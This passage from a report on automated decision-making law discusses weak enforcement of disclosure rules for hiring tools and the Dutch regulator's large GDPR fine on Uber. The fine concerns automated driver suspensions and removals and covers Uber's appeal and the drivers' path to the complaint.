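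Even a working hotline would miss many violations, because candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool that nobody told them about. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the fine does little to deter violations that neither the candidate nor the department is likely to notice.

### The fine on Uber

The largest recent European case began in 2020, when the French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published on 8 October 2026, the Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom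 it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Uber had also permanently removed some drivers with persistently low ratings, and had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

The authority took the decision on 17 August, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters). The fine is the second largest yet under the GDPR. Uber disputes the findings. It says that it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that low ratings led to the removal of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. It has appealed, and Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn such fines after years of argument.

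If the fine stands, it will show that breaking the rules on automated decisions can be very expensive. It is weaker evidence that a modest duty to inform people has much effect by itself. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly. The new case is serious mostly, it seems, because of the finding that a computer cut off people's income with no human involvement.

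The case also shows how individual rights and official powers can work together. The Swiss group PersonalData.io helped French drivers request data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work, which eventually led to the Dutch investigation. The drivers could not have fined Uber or inspected its systems themselves, but the regulator acted on their complaint. However, six years passed between the complaint and the decision, and the fine does not compensate the drivers for the income they lost. PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action to seek that compensation.
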